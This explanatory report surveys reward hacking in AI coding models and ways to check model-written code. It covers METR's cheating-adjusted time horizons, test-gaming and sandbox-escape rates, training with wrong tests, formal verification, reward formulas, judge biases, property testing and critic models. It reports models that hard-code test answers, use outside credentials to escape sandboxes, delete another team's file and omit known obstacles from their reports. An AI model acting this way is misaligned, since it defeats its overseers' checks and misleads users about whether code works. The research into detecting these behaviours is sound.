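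| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A 270-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the longest task. After METR removed the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain.

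METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But the largest figure is the relevant one for training, because an automatic reward on the same tasks would treat undetected cheating as success. The developer would then see a model that appeared to handle weeks of work.

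### Rates for newer models

Later models cheat less on tests designed to provoke cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

More recent figures are much lower, but they measure whether models stay within set limits, not whether their code is correct. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, mostly on tasks they could solve only by escaping it. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards,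 while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Gray Swan, an outside AI security firm, found large differences between companies' models when it ran them through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios go beyond programming. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

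A model that rarely cheats on obvious traps may still exploit ordinary weak tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative study posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The study also included a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to speed up a piece of code, which wasn't designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of the work outside the timed part of the program and tailored its optimisations to the test data. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 probably exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

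### Stronger tests and better problems

More tests lower f, but similar tests lower it by less than their number suggests. Suppose one in 20 randomly generated lists has a short booking inside a long one. The faulty `merge` then passes two random tests 90% of the time, eight tests 66% of the time and 50 tests 8% of the time. A single test written for nested bookings catches the fault every time.

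The most direct evidence that stronger tests improve training is the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which rewarding the model for passing every test made its code more correct.

Developers can also discard bad problems. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew on TACO, a collection of 25,433 contest problems. The researchers took a subset that others had checked, cleaned it further and kept 6,103 problems with at least eight tests each, or 24% of TACO. They didn't train on the discarded problems for comparison, so whether the filtering helped is unknown.

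Dropping the problems that a model always or never solves removes only some of the flawed ones. It removes a problem whose tests no legitimate solution can pass, unless the model finds a shortcut. But if the model passes a quarter of the time by using a shortcut, the problem looks ideal for training. Someone has to inspect the passing programs, or run them on separate tests, to find out why they pass.

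### Training with wrong tests

Chen and colleagues trained models to handle incorrect tests. Their method, Cobalt, starts with recorded attempts in which a model writes a program, sees a failed test and revises its code. It cuts these records off after each step and uses GRPO to train the model to write the next version. The reward depends mainly on the share of tests passed, with adjustments for improvement and format.

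This training improved the models' code, but also made them rely too heavily on test results. To measure the effect, the researchers swapped the expected answers of two visible tests in each of 184 problems. For `merge`, a swapped test might say that [1,4] and [2,5] should give [1,2] and [3,4]. They then let each model revise its programs up to eight times. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended up with fewer correct programs than on their first attempt.

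The researchers counted a revision as reward hacking if the revised program passed a wrong test that the previous version had failed, along with all the correct visible tests. They used GPT-5 to sort these revisions into three types. Hard coding returns the wrong answer for the tested input, logic overfitting changes a more general rule to produce that answer, and semantic drifting solves a different problem in which the wrong answer makes sense. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples.

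| Model | Hard coding | Logic overfitting | Semantic drifting | Total, including others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After training | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |
| R1-Distill 8B, before training | 9 | 26 | 25 | 61 |
| After training | 40 | 70 | 82 | 196 |
| After training that included wrong tests | 23 | 45 | 45 | 119 |

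Each model made more than 20,000 revisions, so even 855 is less than 5% of them. Some of the increase may reflect greater skill, since a weaker model that tries to satisfy a wrong test will often fail. Still, the trained models broke working programs more often in response to bad feedback.

To fix this, Chen and colleagues added recorded attempts with wrong test results, which made up about a third of the new training set. A model that changed a correct program to satisfy a wrong test would then lose reward on the hidden tests. Hacking revisions by Qwen3 8B fell from 855 to 85. On the problems with swapped answers, its pass rate rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4% when trained without these attempts. Qwen3 8B did slightly worse on the ordinary LiveCodeBench problems, while R1-Distill 8B improved.

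Most of Qwen3 8B's remaining hacks were semantic drifting, which is hard to spot because the program follows a consistent rule that isn't the one the user asked for. The method also doesn't help with missing tests. A model that has learned to reject a wrong test of `merge` still gets no signal that it should handle nested bookings.

### Letting the model say that a task can't be done

A model that finds a contradiction between the task and its tests should report it instead of forcing the code to pass. Instructions can make this much more likely. Zhong and colleagues compared a range of prompts, from one that simply asked the model to implement the specification to one that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They also let agents end the task by flagging it for a person. The table shows how often models cheated before and after each change. It also shows how an instruction against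 hacking affected cheating on Anthropic's impossible coding problems, as reported in *Reward Hacking*.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
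| Option to flag the task, SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Instruction against hacking | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Instruction against hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The option to flag a task probably helped because it gave agents a way to stop. The stricter prompt instructed them to stop, but the software kept returning failed tests and requesting another submission. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less and slightly lowered scores on the original tasks.

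Restricting access to the tests also reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating almost never succeeded, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tests.

Prompting a model to flag impossible tasks doesn't change the training reward. If flagging a task earns 0 and a shortcut earns 1, training will teach the model not to flag. A developer could include impossible tasks in training and give a reward of 1 for flagging them and 0 for flagging a task that can be done. Suppose the model solves possible tasks 30% of the time. If half of the tasks that look suspicious are impossible, flagging earns an average of 0.5 and an honest attempt earns 0.15. If only a tenth are impossible, flagging earns 0.1 and an honest attempt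 earns 0.27, so the model should keep trying. But code that always passed by targeting the specific tests would earn 1 in both cases, so the checker would still have to reject it.

Flagging also depends on the model reporting what went wrong. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to the November 2026 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If an agent couldn't run half the tests and doesn't mention it, its user may assume the code was tested.

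## Can proofs, code analysis or combined rewards do better than unit tests?

A proof can do better than unit tests, because it covers inputs that no test tries, if someone has specified exactly what the program must do. Such specifications are hard to write, and models have proved programs correct against specifications that accept wrong answers. Code analysis and model judges can assess security and readability, which ordinary tests don't measure, but neither reliably detects a wrong result. Developers who want code that is both correct and readable therefore have to combine several scores, and some ways of combining them reward a model for making wrong programs more readable.

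### What a proof involves

In formal verification, whoever writes a program also supplies a specification written in logic and a proof that the program meets it on every allowed input. The specification's preconditions define the allowed inputs, and its postconditions define what must be true of the output. Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, turn the program and its specification into logical statements called proof obligations and pass them to an automatic solver. Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics, leaves more of the proof to the author.

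For loops, the solver needs the author to supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. For `merge`, the invariant could be that the merged list covers exactly the same times as the bookings processed so far. The corrected function keeps this true on every pass, but the proof fails for the faulty one because processing [2,3] after [1,10] removes everything after 3.

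*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that a correct program can fail formal verification if its invariants are too weak. It also warns that a program can pass against a specification too weak to capture the intended behaviour. This second problem is more dangerous because the user sees that verification succeeded.

### A proof that accepts the faulty function

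A specification for `merge` might require the output to be sorted and disjoint, meaning that each interval ends before the next one starts. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, even though the requirement sounds like a fair description of merged bookings.

The faulty `merge` also meets this specification. It starts a new interval only when the next booking begins after the last interval ends, so the intervals it returns are always in order and never overlap. A verifier could certify that the function meets the specification on every valid input, despite the bug.

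The specification also has to require that the output and input cover the same points:

```text
for every time x:
    x lies in some output interval
    if and only if
    x lies in some input interval
```

| Program | Output sorted and disjoint | Same points covered |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Yes | No |
| Faulty `merge` | Yes | No |
| Returns the input unchanged | No | Yes |
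| Corrected `merge` | Yes | Yes |

Even the second condition is easy to get wrong. If x can only be a whole number, [1,4] covers the same points as [1,2] and [3,4], so a program could merge two meetings that have an hour between them. If x can be any time, only one list meets both conditions for each input. The program must also merge touching bookings such as [1,4] and [4,6], because both contain the point 4. A user who wants to keep back-to-back meetings separate needs a different specification.

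*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if every correct program satisfies it and complete if every program that satisfies it is correct. "Sorted and disjoint" is sound but incomplete. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for sorting. If the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program can satisfy it by returning any sorted list.

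### How often models can write the proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. For most tasks, the models had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. Zhao and colleagues set harder problems, 77 textbook algorithms and data structures such as red-black trees, and wrote matching specifications in all three languages.

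| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one model | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The figures in the last two rows exclude programs that the verifier accepted but a model judge rejected. Without that filter, Gemini-3 Flash scored 56% in Dafny. Some of the rejected programs passed verification by assuming a contradiction, from which a verifier can prove anything. Others used a simpler algorithm than the task specified, which may not matter to a user who only needs the right output.

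Xie and colleagues tested code, specification and proof writing separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description 97.5% of the time, an adequate specification 57.2% of the time and a valid proof 13.8% of the time. It did all three together on 6.8% of the problems.

Agents can do much better on easier problems. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean tasks adapted from HumanEval, and the models in its original 2025 evaluation solved only one from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same tasks. The agents solved up to 59 under the benchmark's own rules. On the tasks that were sound, they succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, but by a looser standard that relied partly on the agents' own judgement of whether a specification was valid.

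The two results differ so much because many of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. CLEVER gives credit for a specification only if the model proves it equivalent to the reference, so a correct specification can fail when the reference is wrong. In another 13 tasks, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and the model's specification followed a different one from the reference.

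### Weak specifications in practice

Experts also leave gaps in specifications. Xie and colleagues tested the expert-reviewed specifications in *VeriContest* with deliberately wrong outputs, which a complete postcondition should reject, and found that 60 of the specifications were incomplete. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its postcondition accepted −9 and −8. The same check would expose the weak specification of `merge` if the wrong output were an empty list for [1,4] and [2,5].

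Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from a different language, although a model had already screened the translations for lost conditions.

Verification can guarantee even less than this. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny code that software then converts to Python. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the code, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier checked properties such as whether they terminated, but not whether they returned the right answer. Only 77.4% of all the programs passed the extended HumanEval+ tests.

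Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. Still, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. Weak specifications probably explain some of these failures, and faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny to Rust could explain others. The study doesn't separate these causes.

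This makes proofs most useful where a short specification is much easier to check than the program, as with sorting or merging. They help less with a room-booking site, where much of the job is deciding what the site should do. A specification can also omit things that users take for granted. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes satisfied specifications with exponential-time programs, whose running time can double with each extra item, because the specifications didn't limit running time.

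### Using the verifier as a reward

A developer can use a verifier in place of tests in RLVR. As with tests, an all-or-nothing reward teaches the model nothing on tasks where every attempt fails. The model can also cheat by weakening the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it should prove.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, addressed both problems. They fixed the list of proof obligations before the model started and gave partial credit for the ones it proved. The credit, Ω, is a weighted average over types of obligation:

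Ω = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the share of obligations of type i that the model proved, and wᵢ is the weight of that type. When the task is writing code, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks, such as never reading past the end of a list, have weight 0.5.

Suppose `merge` has the two postconditions above and four safety checks. The faulty function fails one postcondition and passes everything else, so Ω is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. A complete and honest proof earns a bonus of 2, so the corrected function scores 3. If the model deletes the condition about covering the same points, it loses 1 and gets no bonus, so it scores at most 0. If it tells the verifier to assume the condition, it loses 3 and scores at most −2. The faulty function still earns partial credit, but the corrected one scores much higher because of the bonus.

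On held-out Dafny tasks in which a 35-billion-parameter model wrote both the code and the proof, this training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with an all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0%, and fine-tuning on reference proofs lowered the rate to 53.2%. The 93.5% is probably a little too high, because Ma and colleagues used the same held-out tasks to choose the best version of the model. They did the same for the other two methods, so this doesn't explain the gap between the three methods.

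Ma and colleagues also trained the model to fix real bugs in Python projects. It had to write a patch and a separate small program that captured the required behaviour and came with a proof. The share of bugs it fixed, according to the projects' hidden tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of small programs it fully verified reached 88.1%. The proof applied only to the small program, so the patch could still be wrong. They treated the tests as the main measure.

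Every task came with a specification, so none of this training taught the model to write one. *Re:Form* (2025) trains a model to write specifications and rewards those that the verifier finds consistent with the code. A trivial specification would earn that reward, so *Re:Form* adds a second reward based on the logical subset relation, which can be used to compare how much two specifications rule out. *ATLAS* (2025) instead checks its training data for soundness and completeness. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the checked data solved 65.8% of a set of Dafny tasks within five attempts, compared with 58.4% when trained on unchecked data.

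### Rewards from code analysis

A static analyser checks a program's text for known kinds of fault without running it. For example, it can detect a database query that includes whatever a user types, which lets an attacker insert their own commands.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a training method called REAL in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Its reward combines analysers that detect security and maintainability faults with unit tests that check the program's behaviour. The method needs no reference solutions, and the researchers report that it beat earlier methods when they assessed function and quality together.

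The tests are essential to this. An analyser could flag `merge` for its missing type annotations, which state what kind of value each variable holds, but it would not flag the missing `max`. A program that does nothing has no security holes, so a model rewarded only for a report with no warnings could learn to write very little.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a small pilot study, gave function a weight of 0.6 in the reward and security a weight of 0.4. It tested four versions of a small model on 20 problems each. Three versions passed no tests on any problem, yet their average reward was 0.40. All of it came from the security score, because the analyser found no faults in any of the programs. Twenty problems per version are too few to show much about whether the method works, but the result illustrates the risk of adding the two scores together.

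### Scoring the reasoning or each function

A developer could train a second model to score the reasoning that a coding model writes before its code, but the coding model might then learn to write impressive reasoning followed by wrong code.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, avoid this by giving credit for reasoning only if the program passes every test:

R = format + tests + tests × reasoning

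The format and test scores are each 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. To train the model that scores reasoning, the researchers had another model write explanations, then improve some and worsen others by adding factual errors or gaps in the logic.

This also lets GRPO use groups in which every program passes, because the model can still learn to prefer the better reasoning. After this training, a seven-billion-parameter model scored an average of 57.4% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% after training on tests alone and 50.4% before any of this training. Nearly all the gain over tests alone came from LiveCodeBench's easy and medium problems and from BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, the trained model scored 86.6%, slightly below its original 88.4%.

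*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) scores parts of the program instead. The researchers prompt a model to divide its code into short, documented functions. After each function, a second model estimates how likely the finished program is to be correct. To train the second model, they have a language model complete an unfinished program several times and count how many versions work. These counts give noisy estimates, so they correct them using test results from finished programs.

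*FunPRM* picks one of eight programs by scoring their functions, without training the coding model. This raised o4-mini's score on 131 LiveCodeBench problems from 77.1% to 80.9%. A simpler method that scored only whole programs reached 79.4%, so scoring each function helped solve about two more problems. Developers also found the code more readable, though that may be mostly because the prompt asked the model to divide it into functions.

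*FunPRM* averages the scores, which is a weakness because an error in the last function lowers only one of them. A program with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.70 and beats one that scores 0.65 throughout, even though the final 0.1 means the finished program is probably wrong.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a language model the task and a whole program and ask for a score, or ask which of two programs is better. This requires no tests or formal specification, and the model can take readability into account. But a model that only reads the code can make the same mistakes as a person who does the same.

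Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* by changing superficial features of programs, such as variable names and comments, without changing what the programs did. The changes biased every judge they tested, sometimes in the program's favour and sometimes against it. Asking a judge to write test cases before scoring the program didn't remove the bias.

The order in which a judge sees two programs also affects its choice. In the experiments by Mokhova and colleagues on coding style, one model never picked the same program in both orders. Developers can catch this by asking every question twice with the programs swapped, but swapping doesn't remove a preference for confident comments. A judge that relies on the explanation that came with `merge` will miss the bug.

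These biases do more damage in training than in a one-off comparison. If adding a comment such as "handles every edge case" raises the score even slightly, the coding model can learn to add it every time. A developer can check for this by giving the judge the same program with and without its comments. If the verdict on correctness changes, the judge isn't fit to reward correctness, though it may still help compare the readability of programs that pass the tests.

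### Adding scores or multiplying them

Suppose a developer gives each program a correctness score c, which is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and a quality score q between 0 and 1. The developer can add them, for a reward of c + λq, or multiply them, for a reward of c(1 + λq), where λ sets how much quality counts.

In a hypothetical example with λ at 0.25, version A of a model passes more often, while version B writes better code. For simplicity, the example assumes that each version's passing and failing programs have the same average quality.

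| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average quality | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average reward, c + λq | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Average reward, c(1 + λq) | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Adding the scores favours version B, which fails more often. Multiplying them favours version A, because quality earns nothing when the program fails.

Both formulas rank any passing program above any failing one, since a failing program can earn at most 0.25. They differ when a problem is so hard that every program in a group fails. Suppose four of eight wrong programs have a quality of 0.9 and the other four have a quality of 0.4. Under the sum, their rewards are 0.225 and 0.10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the programs had passed. This strongly pushes the model to write tidier wrong code on problems it can't solve.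 Under the product, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

The product doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first, though. It favours version B when λ is above about 0.48, compared with 0.2 for the sum. A developer who wants no loss of correctness has to track the pass rate separately and lower λ if the pass rate falls.

### The cost of making answers easy to check

Readable code can be worth some loss of correctness if it helps people find the remaining errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), and found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder for people to check.

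Their alternative is a game between models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, learns both to write correct solutions that convince the verifier (the "helpful" role) and to write wrong solutions that fool it (the "sneaky" role). The researchers repeat this over several rounds, so the verifier learns from the wrong solutions that fooled it in earlier rounds.

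As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the small model, not people, had taken part in the training. But the helpful prover got fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They didn't test code. Programs can be long and readers can run them, so the size of the tax could be quite different for code.

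### Correctness first, or both at once?

The case for putting correctness first is that a readable program with the wrong output is still wrong, and people may be more likely to trust it. Tests are also more reliable than ratings of quality, on which experienced programmers often disagree. Tidying `merge` won't add the missing `max`, but a team can tidy a working program later and rerun the tests to see whether anything broke.

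But people have to review and maintain the code. METR's maintainers turned down some working patches because the code was poor quality. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers missed more of the mistakes made by the model whose code was harder to read. If the tests miss a bug, a reviewer may be the only one left to catch it, and readable code gives them a better chance.

*SWE-IF* found that most models solve fewer problems when users add instructions about style, and both sides can use this result. It suggests that asking for quality can reduce correctness. But users will ask for quality anyway, so a model trained only to pass tests may lose more correctness in real use than one trained for correctness and quality together.

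Rewarding quality only in programs that pass seems the best compromise, because it improves readability without rewarding polish on known failures, but it still depends on the tests. The faulty `merge` passes the four weak tests, none of which has one booking inside another, and with a quality of 0.9 it gets a reward of 1.225. A correct but clumsy version with a quality of 0.4 gets 1.10, so the multiplied reward would teach the model to prefer the wrong program. Adding one test with a nested booking would reverse that preference.

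## How can someone using model-written code find out whether it works?

Someone using model-written code can learn the most by running it on many generated inputs and checking each result against a rule it should satisfy or the output of a simpler program. Reviews by people and by other models can find faults that nobody thought to test for, but they miss many faults too. Asking the model that wrote the code whether it works is one of the weaker checks, though starting a new conversation and asking a specific question both help.

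### What a run of passing tests shows

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and someone tests it on n inputs drawn at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

A program with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below it.

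| Random tests, all passed | Failure rate is below | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Passing three tests is weak evidence that a program works. A program that fails on half of all inputs will pass three random tests one time in eight. In the pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average.

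The bound assumes that the tests are drawn independently and at random from the inputs that matter, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Suppose a tester generates 300 lists of one-hour meetings for the faulty `merge` function. No one-hour meeting fits inside another with time to spare, so every test passes. The 1% bound then applies only to an office that books nothing but one-hour meetings. Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for inputs that make the program fail.

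The bound doesn't apply to tests picked by hand. One well-chosen test, such as a nested booking for `merge`, can be more useful than hundreds of random ones, while tests picked because their answers are easy to work out may be less useful than random ones.

### Stating a rule and generating inputs

Few people will work out 300 expected answers by hand. In property-based testing, the tester instead states a rule that every correct result must obey, and software generates inputs and checks the rule on each. Merging bookings shouldn't change the hours when the room is busy, which gives a rule for `merge`:

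```python
import random

def hours(intervals):
    return {h for start, end in intervals for h in range(start, end)}

def random_bookings():
    bookings = []
    for _ in range(2):
        start = random.randint(0, 9)
        end = random.randint(start + 1, 10)
        bookings.append([start, end])
    return bookings

for _ in range(300):
    bookings = random_bookings()
    assert hours(merge(bookings)) == hours(bookings), bookings
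```

The function `hours` turns a list of bookings into the set of hours they cover, so [1,4] becomes the hours starting at 1, 2 and 3. The generator makes two random bookings between 0 and 10. The loop at the end checks the rule up to 300 times and stops at the first input that breaks it.

The faulty `merge` breaks the rule whenever one booking falls strictly inside the other, which happens in about 15% of the pairs from this generator. Three random pairs would miss the bug 60% of the time and 20 pairs would miss it 3.5% of the time, while 300 pairs are almost certain to expose it.

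The first failing input might be awkward, such as [2,9] and [4,7]. Property-based testing libraries, like Hypothesis for Python, also search for a simpler input that fails in the same way. The simplest here is [0,3] and [1,2], for which the faulty function returns [0,2] and loses the hour from 2 to 3.

As with the formal specification of `merge`, one rule isn't enough, so the tester also needs to check that no two intervals in the result overlap.

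### Comparing with a slow, obvious version

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. EvalPlus used it to compare models' programs with reference solutions. Someone without a reference solution can often write one that is too slow for real use but simple enough to trust:

```python
def slow_merge(intervals):
    busy = hours(intervals)
    result = []
    for h in sorted(busy):
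        if h - 1 in busy:
            result[-1][1] = h + 1
        else:
            result.append([h, h + 1])
    return result
```

This version finds every busy hour and joins the consecutive ones. It doesn't need `max`, because the hours arrive in order. To use it, the tester replaces the last line of the earlier test:

```python
    assert merge(bookings) == slow_merge(bookings), bookings
```

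For [0,3] and [1,2], `slow_merge` returns [0,3] and the faulty `merge` returns [0,2], so the test stops and prints the two bookings. The test compares the whole answer, so it also catches a function that returns overlapping bookings unchanged. But `slow_merge` handles only whole hours and always joins back-to-back meetings.

If the same model writes both versions, both can be based on the same misreading of the request, and the test will still pass.

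When a model translates or restructures an existing program, users can check the new program's behaviour against the old one's. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) used this approach to test 11 models on 60 short functions written for Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. Each model converted each function to Python 3 under three prompts, and the researchers compared each converted function's behaviour with the original's.

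Behaviour changed in 39.7% of attempts on 20 functions chosen because a careless conversion would change the result without causing an error, compared with 7.0% on 20 functions that needed no real conversion. Division caused most of the changes. The expression `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. Across all 60 functions, a prompt stressing that other programs depended on the function had the highest rate of changed behaviour, about 32%, compared with 19% for a plain instruction to preserve behaviour.

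Test results also depend on how the test compares outputs. Dividing 4 by 2 gives the whole number 2 in Python 2 and the decimal 2.0 in Python 3. Python's ordinary equality test treats these as equal, but a program that uses the result as a position in a list will crash on 2.0. With the ordinary test, the rate of changed behaviour would have been about 27% instead of 39.7%.

### Asking the model that wrote the code

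Reddy and colleagues then gave each model the original function and its own conversion, without telling it who had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. The models approved 83 (31.7%) of the 262 trap-function conversions that had changed the original's behaviour.

The average combines two different groups. Six of the 11 models rejected all of their own faulty conversions, while the other five approved between 21% and 100% of theirs. A model that rejected everything would also have a perfect record on this measure, so a team choosing a reviewer should check how often it rejects good code. The model that approved all its errors could sometimes explain them. In one review, it correctly wrote that division works differently in Python 2 and Python 3, but then concluded that both versions of the function behaved the same because they used the same division operator.

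The functions were at most ten lines long. Many of the models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer of these particular mistakes. A team still has reason to test its chosen model as a reviewer, because the models that made the fewest errors weren't consistently the ones that caught them. For example, the model that most often changed a function's behaviour caught every case as a reviewer.

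A model also reviews code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and then rate how likely the patches were to be correct. When the patch appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, the ratings separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in a later reply in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for wrong patches.

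An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what other studies have found for models' confidence in their code, so these patches may have been unusually easy to tell apart. The drop from that score is more informative than the score itself. Merely telling a model that it had written the patch didn't produce the bias, and letting it reason for longer didn't consistently remove it. Someone who wants a model's opinion of its own code can avoid most of this bias by pasting the code into a new conversation.

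Asking a model a specific question can also bring out knowledge that a general question doesn't. In *The Bug That Shipped*, an informal experiment by Vagabond Research, five models wrote code for ten common situations in which programs fail after release, then reviewed it. Over more than 3,000 trials, the models caught the critical failure 13% of the time in an open-ended review and every time when asked about it directly.

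One task was to write a scheduler for jobs such as sending a daily email. The models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from interfering with each other, and their reviews called it reasonable. When asked what would happen if two copies of the program ran at once, they explained that the lock worked only within one copy, so users would get two emails. In another task, the code loaded a whole database table into memory, but the review praised it for reading the table a little at a time.

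The comparison exaggerates the practical benefit of direct questions, because a person who asks about two copies running at once already suspects the problem. The models also reviewed the code in the same session in which they had written it, which worked less well in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues. But a team could keep a list of questions to reuse, covering very large inputs, repeated requests, two copies running at once and, for code that handles bookings, one interval inside another.

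### OpenAI's critic model

A separate model can review the code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out bugs to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for RLHF.

To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and describe each as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT was therefore also trained on human approval, but from people who knew where the bug was.

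CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, which nobody had inserted, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

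The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false alarms.

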